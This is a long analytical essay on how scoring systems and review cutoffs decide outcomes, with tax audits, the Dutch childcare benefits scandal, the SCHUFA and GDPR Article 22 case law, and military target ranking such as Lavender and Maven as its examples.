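Adaptive bin sampling starts with a model that predicts how much tax an audit of each return would add. The agency can audit a few of the highest-ranked returns outright. It sorts returns into bins with similar predicted amounts. To fill the remaining audit places, it repeatedly draws a bin at random, with better odds for bins with higher predictions, and then picks a random return from that bin. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours those bins, ranging from nearly an ordinary lottery to nearly working down a ranked queue.

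Since the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven draw by dividing each result by that chance. Suppose 1,000 returns include 100 high-risk ones, which underreport $4,000 on average, and 900 low-risk ones, which underreport $200. The agency audits 15 from the first bin and five from the second. If the audited returns are typical of their bins, the plain average of the 20 results is $3,050. In the corrected estimate, each high-risk result stands for about 6.7 returns and each low-risk result for 180:

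(15 × $4,000 × 100 ÷ 15 + 5 × $200 × 180) ÷ 1,000 = $580

That is the true average for all 1,000 returns. But the estimate now depends heavily on five low-risk audits. If one of them found an extra $5,000, the estimate would rise by $900. The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one year. Drawing more low-risk returns would make the estimate steadier but reduce revenue.

Henderson and colleagues tested adaptive bin sampling on random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the full population of taxpayers. Always choosing the highest predictions raised a lot of revenue but badly biased the estimates of the tax gap. Adding a small share of random choices removed much of the bias but was not guaranteed to do so. Adaptive bin sampling raised comparable revenue, and its estimates were noisier but had no systematic bias. Always choosing the riskiest cases did better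 on the tax data than in Revelas and colleagues' insurance simulations, but only as a way of finding money.

The methods that raised more revenue also tended to audit more high earners and fewer people whose returns needed no change. But one method, designed to favour uncertain predictions, audited more high earners because the model's errors are larger for them, and it did not raise more revenue. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its selection methods.

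### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Netherlands, being wrongly selected could harm a family far more than a delayed refund would. The government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated it in 2020. The tax authorities pay the money in advance and calculate the final amount later, so some parents always have to pay money back.

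In 2013, the tax authorities began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, drawing largely on the data protection authority's findings. Developers had compared past applications that officials judged correct with ones they judged incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points, and added up the points for each application. It also adjusted itself over time without a programmer specifying the changes.

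The system automatically approved applications with low scores. Those with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check, and the authorities suspended those families' payments straight away. Officials did not know why a score was high, so they could not check whether the suspicious detail had an innocent explanation and had to look for anything that might be wrong.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This argument is weak because, although the model treated all foreigners alike, it gave them a higher score than Dutch citizens with otherwise identical applications. The records used to train it could also reflect past bias, as critics say child removals in Allegheny County do.

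The data protection authority later fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data, according to Computable. Besides the citizenship factor, the fine covered records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the tax authorities should have deleted by January 2014 but had kept and used.

### The model's part and the recovery rules

After the model put a family under suspicion, separate rules determined the consequences. A missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received and stop future payments. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and poorer parents often owed more because they had received more.

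Another cutoff, unrelated to the risk score, made this worse. If the authorities had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, officials assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parents could not repay in instalments. The authorities used this limit to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, so here too a rule replaced individual judgement because time was short.

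The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Officials also selected families without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The strict enforcement policy dates from 2011, two years before the model. The model therefore doesn't explain the whole scandal, and Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" part of the affair.

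The recovery rules explain most of the severity of the harm, and the model helps to explain why it fell unequally. If officials had chosen families by lottery but kept the same rules, they would still have ruined people over missing signatures, though not disproportionately people without Dutch citizenship. If they had kept the model but asked parents to correct small mistakes, foreign parents would still have faced more checks and suspended payments, but few would have lost their homes.

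The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The government also admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for social assistance applications. The city wanted it to be fair and open to inspection, according to the newspaper Trouw. In the city's public register entry, the model is described as using 15 data points to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy". An enforcement employee then checked the result. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier benefit claims among the data.

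The Smart Check model learned which past applications had needed further investigation. This target is broader than fraud, since honest mistakes can also need investigation. The labels depended on which applications staff had chosen to investigate, so Smart Check had the selective labels problem despite its careful design.

Amsterdam ran a pilot from April to July 2023 and then abandoned the project, as Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was astonished to learn in February 2023 that it planned to score every application. The commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes a model that was at first biased against migrants and men, and later against Dutch nationals and women.

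A reversal like this can happen even when developers test for bias carefully. They can make the rate of wrong flags equal for two groups in past applications, but if new applicants differ from past ones, the correction may be too strong or too weak. A city has to keep measuring after the launch, and it needs to check some applications that scored below the threshold to learn whether the model misses more errors in one group than in another.

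In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. Agencies would still have to choose whom to check, and the simplest alternative is a lottery. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error and staff can check 100. A lottery would find about five errors and trouble 95 people whose applications were fine. A model with 20% precision would find 20 errors and trouble 80 people, but those 80 could be the same kinds of people every year, while a lottery spreads the burden evenly. How much that matters depends largely on how a check affects an innocent family. If it means one letter and no interruption in payments, the model may be worth using. If payments stop on the day of selection, as they did for Dutch parents, the case for a lottery is much stronger, though there is an even better case for changing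 that rule.

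## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

Models like the Dutch one also raise a legal question, because EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes on its own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

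Article 22 works as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Recital 71 lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law can authorise, so governments can permit many of the rankings tax and benefit agencies use.

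Organisations usually rely on the word "solely" in Article 22, arguing that the article doesn't apply if a person takes the final decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that systems which supplement human judgment appear to escape the ban, and calls the rule that preceded Article 22 a "dead letter".

The defence fails if the person's role is a formality. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, Uber failed to show meaningful human intervention, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on netzpolitik.org. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

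An organisation with a ranked queue can often pass this test for the cases it reviews by giving reviewers the files, the time and the power to disagree. But that doesn't settle whether the ranking that determined which cases they saw is itself a decision.

### The loan refusal and the ruling

The leading case on this point is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2023. A lender refused a loan to OQ, a German woman, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay from how others with similar characteristics behaved. It told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which data it used and how it weighed them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

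OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies only when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but under recital 71 it may include "a measure", and the CJEU found the term broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. SCHUFA's scoring was automated because it was profiling, the GDPR's term for using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics.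 The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

This reasoning changes which step has to involve a person. If the decision is the bank's refusal, a loan officer who considers the application can keep it outside Article 22. But if the decision is the score, it has already been made without human involvement when the officer sees it, and the officer's review matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

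The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the score had counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank could not have supplied it because lenders generally don't have it.

The judgment still allows credit scoring, but a score that lenders rely on this heavily needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one, according to the law firm Michalsons. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that it does, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

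### Which other scores the judgment covers

Some lawyers and regulators read the ruling broadly. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. Hamburg's data protection authority went further on the day of the judgment and discussed its consequences for AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. On that view, a score that selects cases for review could also be a decision.

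There are good reasons to read the judgment more narrowly. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, finds it less clear that a SCHUFA score is a decision at all, and notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behave. A court that found staff treating a score as one consideration among several could reach the opposite result. The concern about a gap is also weaker when an organisation acts on its own scores, as when a tax agency both scores returns and audits them, because it can't claim that another company holds the information.

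An Austrian case suggests that this difference isn't decisive. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the public employment service, whose software estimated job seekers' prospects so that advisers could sort them into groups. The software and the advisers belonged to the same agency. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined a job seeker's group, and sent the case back for findings on how advisers used the estimate.

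The CJEU returned to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This removes much of the obstacle that OQ faced. But the right exists only for automated decisions, so it doesn't help a person below a cutoff unless leaving a case unreviewed counts as such a decision.

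### Three people and a cutoff

Applying SCHUFA to a ranked queue is an interpretation rather than settled law, because the case was not about review capacity. The argument is stronger for a queue in one respect, because a place below the cutoff always rules out review, while a low credit score almost always led to refusal.

Binns and Veale (2021) identified this problem before the judgment. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, they point out that a system can have adequate human input in general and still automate the outcome for a subset of people. Carefully reviewing 3% of cases doesn't show that the other 97% had adequate human input. But Article 22 also requires that the decision concern the person invoking the Article and affect them significantly. Three invented examples show how its application can depend on this requirement.

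| Person | Solely automated decision? | Does it concern them? | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimant whom software selects and an official then reviews | The selection may be one; a genuine review is not | Yes | Yes if selection stops payments; doubtful if it only leads to a check |
| Woman whose report of a fake nude image of herself expires unread | Arguably | Probably, because the image shows her | Probably significant |
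| Victim of a fraudster whose bank account nobody examined | Possibly, about the fraudster | Probably not | Serious harm, but to someone the software didn't score |

The claimant can't easily challenge the final ruling if the official was free to clear the application, so the selection for review is a better target. A Dutch court considered a similar issue in the case of SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to find possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect, though not a legal one. It left open whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 because it decided the case on the right to private life. The claimant's argument is much stronger if selection also stops a family's payments, as it did in the Dutch childcare scheme.

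The claimant could also argue that the official drew strongly on the score, but this is hard to prove from how often officials agree with the software. If officials reject 90 of 100 selected claims, they may be following the software, or the software may be good at finding invalid claims. The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County provided better evidence, because researchers could check whether staff followed scores that were wrong.

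For the woman whose report expires, the result is the same as if the platform had automatically refused her request, as a lender might refuse a request for credit, even though the platform would probably say that it decided nothing and only ran out of time. With the same staff, a higher score would have put her report in front of a reviewer, which weakens any argument the platform might make that a shortage of staff caused the expiry.

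Her main difficulty is that the software evaluated the post, whereas recital 71 refers to evaluating "personal aspects" of the person affected. The image is her personal data, but an estimate of whether it breaks a rule gives little information about her character or behaviour. A court could decide either way. If the court applied Article 22 and the platform relied on its contract with her, the platform would have to offer human intervention, which she never got.

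The fraud victim has the weakest claim, because the bank's software scored the fraudster and the outcome favoured him. Article 22 protects people from automated decisions about themselves, and does little for those who suffer because software rated somebody else as harmless. The claim is stronger when the victim's own data produced the score, as when card companies score a cardholder's payments or New York's model estimates a child's risk. The cardholder or child could argue that the decision concerned them, but would still have to show that missing an extra check affected them significantly.

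Binns and Veale ask whether a decision's significance should depend on the effects it could have or only on those it does have. Suppose a card company leaves the 100,000 payments below its review cutoff unchecked, and 100 of them are fraudulent. If only actual effects count, the same rule might produce a significant decision for 100 cardholders and an insignificant one for the other 99,900, and the company couldn't tell in advance which were which. If possible effects count, Article 22 might apply to all 100,000, including people who would be glad their payments weren't delayed.

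### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing the current right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. At present, a company may struggle to show that automation is necessary if a person could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would not rule out the exception.

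*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the change to the Uber case. They conclude that it would have made it easier for Uber to argue that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection.

EU governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the change of structure. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The second draft kept the ban and its limited exceptions, according to the Council's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But that draft also adopted the looser reading of the contract exception, in a recital stating that automation need not be the only way to take the decision.

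The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and negotiations will follow (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The outcome is hard to predict because there are more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

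Neither the change of structure nor the looser contract exception affects what counts as a decision, so the SCHUFA reasoning would remain relevant. But if more companies could use the contract exception, more people would get human review only if they asked for it after the software had decided.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK has already moved from a ban to a system of safeguards. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

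Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* distinguishes a reviewer who has the discretion to alter a decision from one who rubber-stamps it. This distinction helps with reviewed cases, but nobody reviews the cases below a cutoff, so the question for them is whether leaving a case unreviewed is a significant decision. According to the law firm Wiggin, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, proposes an "expansive" meaning of "decision" that includes "a conclusion or outcome". An expired report has an outcome, so this wording could help the woman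 in the example, though she would still need to show a significant effect on her.

The regulator's consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). Ministers can also make regulations that define which cases have meaningful human involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites criticism that the new test is ambiguous and encourages token involvement, since even a slight human role might exempt a decision from the safeguards.

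The same Act sets a test that is much easier to meet for the intelligence services. Their processing is entirely automated only if it doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An agency could therefore argue that a case nobody opened was not entirely automated, because an analyst could have opened it. The general test depends on human involvement in taking the decision, which is harder to claim for a case no one saw.

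### Complaints to online platforms

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act bears more directly on expired reports. It requires all but the smallest online platforms to run an internal complaints system. Users can complain when a platform removes their post, and people who reported illegal content can complain when the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

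The rule applies only to complaints, so software may still handle the first report alone. It gives the woman in the example a second chance if she knows she can complain and does. It also makes it hard for a platform in the EU to justify closing such a complaint automatically, as Meta did with some appeals.

In principle, then, every complaint must have some human involvement, whatever its score, but the Act doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each one. Having staff only set the rules and check a sample seems hard to reconcile with the ban on purely automated decisions, even though a platform might argue that this counts as supervision, because software alone would still settle every complaint outside the sample.

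Handling complaints under the rule also takes up review capacity. On the invented platform from the first section, staff can review 300 cases a day and leave 9,700 unreviewed. If the cases are reports of illegal content and 5% of the people whose reports go unread complain, the platform receives 485 complaints a day. Its staff couldn't review that many even if they read no new reports, so the platform would have to hire more people or spend less time on each complaint.

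### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to trust its output too much, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. It does not include ordinary content moderation, and it exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

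These duties don't apply yet. The EU adopted a delay on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, Article 14 will not generally require people to see any particular share of cases. An official who can reject every recommendation at the top of a queue may oversee those recommendations effectively without seeing the rest. Arguably, the power to disregard the output must include the power to pull up a case from below the cutoff, since a ranking's output includes its low ranks, but the article doesn't say so explicitly.

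*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in light of SCHUFA, that an organisation can meet its oversight duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It adds that an outsider can almost never prove whether a person really made a decision.

When software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. This means reviewing every match that leads to action, but it doesn't require anyone to check people the software failed to match.

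## Military target lists: which nominations analysts examine

Software can nominate people and places for an army to attack much faster than analysts can check the nominations. A nomination that nobody examines should, by default, not lead to a strike, so a shortage of analysts ought to protect anyone ranked too low to be checked. But an army under pressure to strike more can shorten each check until analysts can get through the whole list. A person then approves every nomination, though after so brief a check the approval may be worth very little.

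### From detection to strike

The US military's "kill chain", the series of steps before a strike, has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes a similar process, in which an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. When software nominates targets, the process looks roughly like this.

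| Stage | What happens | What can run short |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or analysts find a possible target in images, intercepted calls or other data | Sensors and recent data |
| Scoring | Software rates or ranks the candidates | Very little, since one more score costs almost nothing |
| Verification | An analyst checks that the target is military | Analysts' time |
| Legal and collateral checks | Specialists weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage | Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists |
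| Approval | A commander decides | The commander's time |
| Strike | Crews attack | Aircraft and weapons |

Software adds most capacity at the first two stages, so nominations and the software's mistakes pile up at verification and the checks that follow. Air Force Times cites old Pentagon data, from 2024, in which the US military's Maven system identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts.

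Military planners used ranked lists with cutoffs long before they had such software. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-20-10*, an older targeting manual, describes a prioritised list with a "cut line" that shows which targets forces will not strike. That line depends on competing priorities and the available aircraft and weapons, not on how many nominations analysts can check. Analysts have more time for each target when weapons are the main limit, but when weapons are plentiful, the checks delay strikes and commanders have a reason to shorten them.

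### A cutoff and a hurried approval

Suppose analysts have 100 hours to deal with 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A full check takes an hour and catches 90% of errors, while a six-minute check catches 20%. For simplicity, assume that errors are equally common at every rank and that analysts never reject a correct nomination.

| | Full checks down to a cutoff | A short check for everything |
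|---|---|---|
| Nominations checked | 100 | 1,000 |
| Nominations left unexamined and not struck | 900 | 0 |
| Correct nominations approved | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 1 | 80 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 1.1% | 8.2% |

With short checks, the army can say that a person reviewed every target, but it approves 80 times as many wrong ones. It also approves ten times as many correct ones, which is why a commander might choose this method. Unlike a bank short of investigators, which misses some crimes whatever it does, an army short of analysts can strike less, although that may leave enemies free to attack its soldiers or civilians.

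### What unnamed officers said about Lavender

Most public claims about how Israel used its Lavender system in Gaza come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke to the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call for +972's *'Lavender'* (2024). Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims, and the IDF rejects many of them.

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets, though the IDF did not necessarily attack them all.

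The threshold for attack changed with the demand for targets. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". His superiors kept pressing for more targets. U.S. Bank also set score thresholds to produce a chosen number of cases, but it did so to limit the work of a small staff.

The officers said that the IDF let staff adopt Lavender's results automatically after checking a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The sample suggested that 90% of the people Lavender selected had links to Hamas. If the sample contained 300 people, the true figure was probably between about 86% and 93%.

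But such a sample measures accuracy only for the threshold in use when staff drew it. Suppose that threshold selected 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If the army then lowers the threshold to select 37,000, and only 70% of the additional 17,000 are militants, it adds 5,100 errors, and the overall error rate rises from 10% to 19%. B. said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The army would have needed a new sample after each change.

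The result also depends on what counts as a correct selection. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct selections.

The officers said that for alleged junior militants, the remaining human check was whether the target was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss those errors.

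The army also reviewed the risk to civilians less individually when the target was junior. Two sources said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, without weighing each case separately. B. said this limit later fell to five and then rose again.

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and the tracking of tens of thousands of people came some weeks later. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is difficult to estimate how many people died after a 20-second check.

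### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

A longer IDF statement, updated in October 2026, also covers the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that lists buildings and other structures to attack. The IDF says the tool suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion before seeking approval. It says commanders must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. The IDF denies that either tool selects targets or can be the sole basis for choosing one.

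Part of the dispute is about whether officers follow the rules in practice. The IDF's procedures could require an independent examination even if officers under pressure spent only 20 seconds on it. The statement doesn't say how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject, and those figures would help settle this point more than a description of the rules.

That can't explain the dispute over what Lavender is, because a database that only organises intelligence would not rate everyone in Gaza. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on unnamed officers. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an intelligence commander, "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that Israeli intelligence had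 ranked people in this way, including in 2021, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results in the later war.

Even by the IDF's account, the Gospel influences which buildings analysts research. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

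The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, handles much of the process from detecting a target to striking it. The original project began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, and the system can now also recommend military actions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the forces that could strike it, and orders the attack.

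US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets, or about 21 an hour, in the first 96 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets on the first day, or about 42 an hour, and more than 13,000 by 9 April (Vision of Humanity, *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*).

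These figures measure how fast forces attacked targets, not how fast analysts reviewed them. Planners can verify a target months before a war, so the figures don't mean that someone approved a target every minute and a half. They also exclude nominations that analysts rejected. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month, but that number doesn't show how many people verify targets, because Marines also use Maven for routine reports.

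The evidence that Maven ranked targets in Iran comes from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that it helped with "target prioritization", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays the Post's report that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ordered them by importance. Importance here would mean military value, so commanders could use the ranking to decide what to hit first, but not to identify which nominations are most likely to be wrong.

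### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry anonymously described the causes to Bloomberg. As of 21 September 2026, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

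The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, but the US target database still listed the building as military. The Los Angeles Times article reports that one analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff later fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes.

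The school was therefore near the top of the list, and its high priority may have left less time to check it. Targets for the first hour of a war have to be ready by then, but analysts can wait for new images of targets for the second week. If this happens generally, the highest-ranked nominations get less scrutiny than those below them, the reverse of what happens in a bank's queue of alerts.

Several checks failed or never took place. According to Harici, which relays CNN's reporting, the database carried automatic warnings about old intelligence, and a senior officer had to approve adding a target to a strike list. Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN senior officers had received messages that the intelligence needed fresh vetting. Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying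 the lists. If so, people approved the school as a target without the fresh vetting that might have removed it.

Centcom's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, never reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and officials told Bloomberg that commanders had decided not to involve the team. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, senators complained that he had also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets (U.S. Senate, 2026).

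One person could not have reviewed the whole list in time, so the order of review would have mattered a great deal. At an assumed 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. A queue sorted by expected civilian deaths might have put the school near the bottom, because the database listed it as a military building. Sorting by the age of the evidence would probably have worked better. Targeting officials had used images about seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

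More time alone might not have helped either. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones. US doctrine also provides for a no-strike list (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *JP 3-60*, 2018), but a school can be added to it only if someone knows it is a school.

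The inquiry's officials said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, according to a person familiar with the work. This could catch errors that people miss, but it could also lead staff to check less if they assume the software has already checked.

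### How rank could decide, and what would prove it

A ranking can determine whom or what analysts consider for attack. According to the officers' account of Lavender, a civilian with a low rating was unlikely to become a target through that system, but one whose phone use resembled a militant's could be nominated repeatedly and would depend on an analyst to notice the mistake each time. Careful analysts remove many such errors, but they have more chances to miss one as the software nominates more people.

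An army could test for this effect by giving analysts a random sample of candidates from across the ranking and having them judge the evidence without seeing the scores, much as New York's child welfare reviewers do. It would also need records of every change in the threshold. If the number of approved targets rose after a change, with no new intelligence about the people concerned, the ranking was deciding much of the outcome.

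A target's importance can also determine which nominations get the fuller checks that could remove them. This has a similar effect to ranking by Lavender's rating. One of +972's sources defended it. He thought verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander, and he accepted that mistakes about junior militants would kill civilians. His reasoning makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasting effort on minor targets, but it is much weaker if the aim is to protect civilians, because a man the system wrongly marks as a junior militant needs a careful check as much as one it wrongly marks as a commander.

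The best evidence of which nominations analysts examine would be a log of each nomination's rank, the minutes spent on it, the checks completed and the reason for any removal. Few removals among low-priority targets would not be enough to show that analysts had neglected them, since those nominations might have been right. An independent team would have to recheck a random sample of them. An army could also plant known errors in an exercise, such as a school with an outdated military label, and measure how many its analysts caught at each rank.

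Evidence from actual strikes is also incomplete. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual full intelligence assessment of the Minab strike. His unnamed sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, while a US official said the internal inquiry was meant to replace the assessment. Assessments after a strike also cover only targets that forces attacked, so they provide no information about nominations that analysts removed or never reached.

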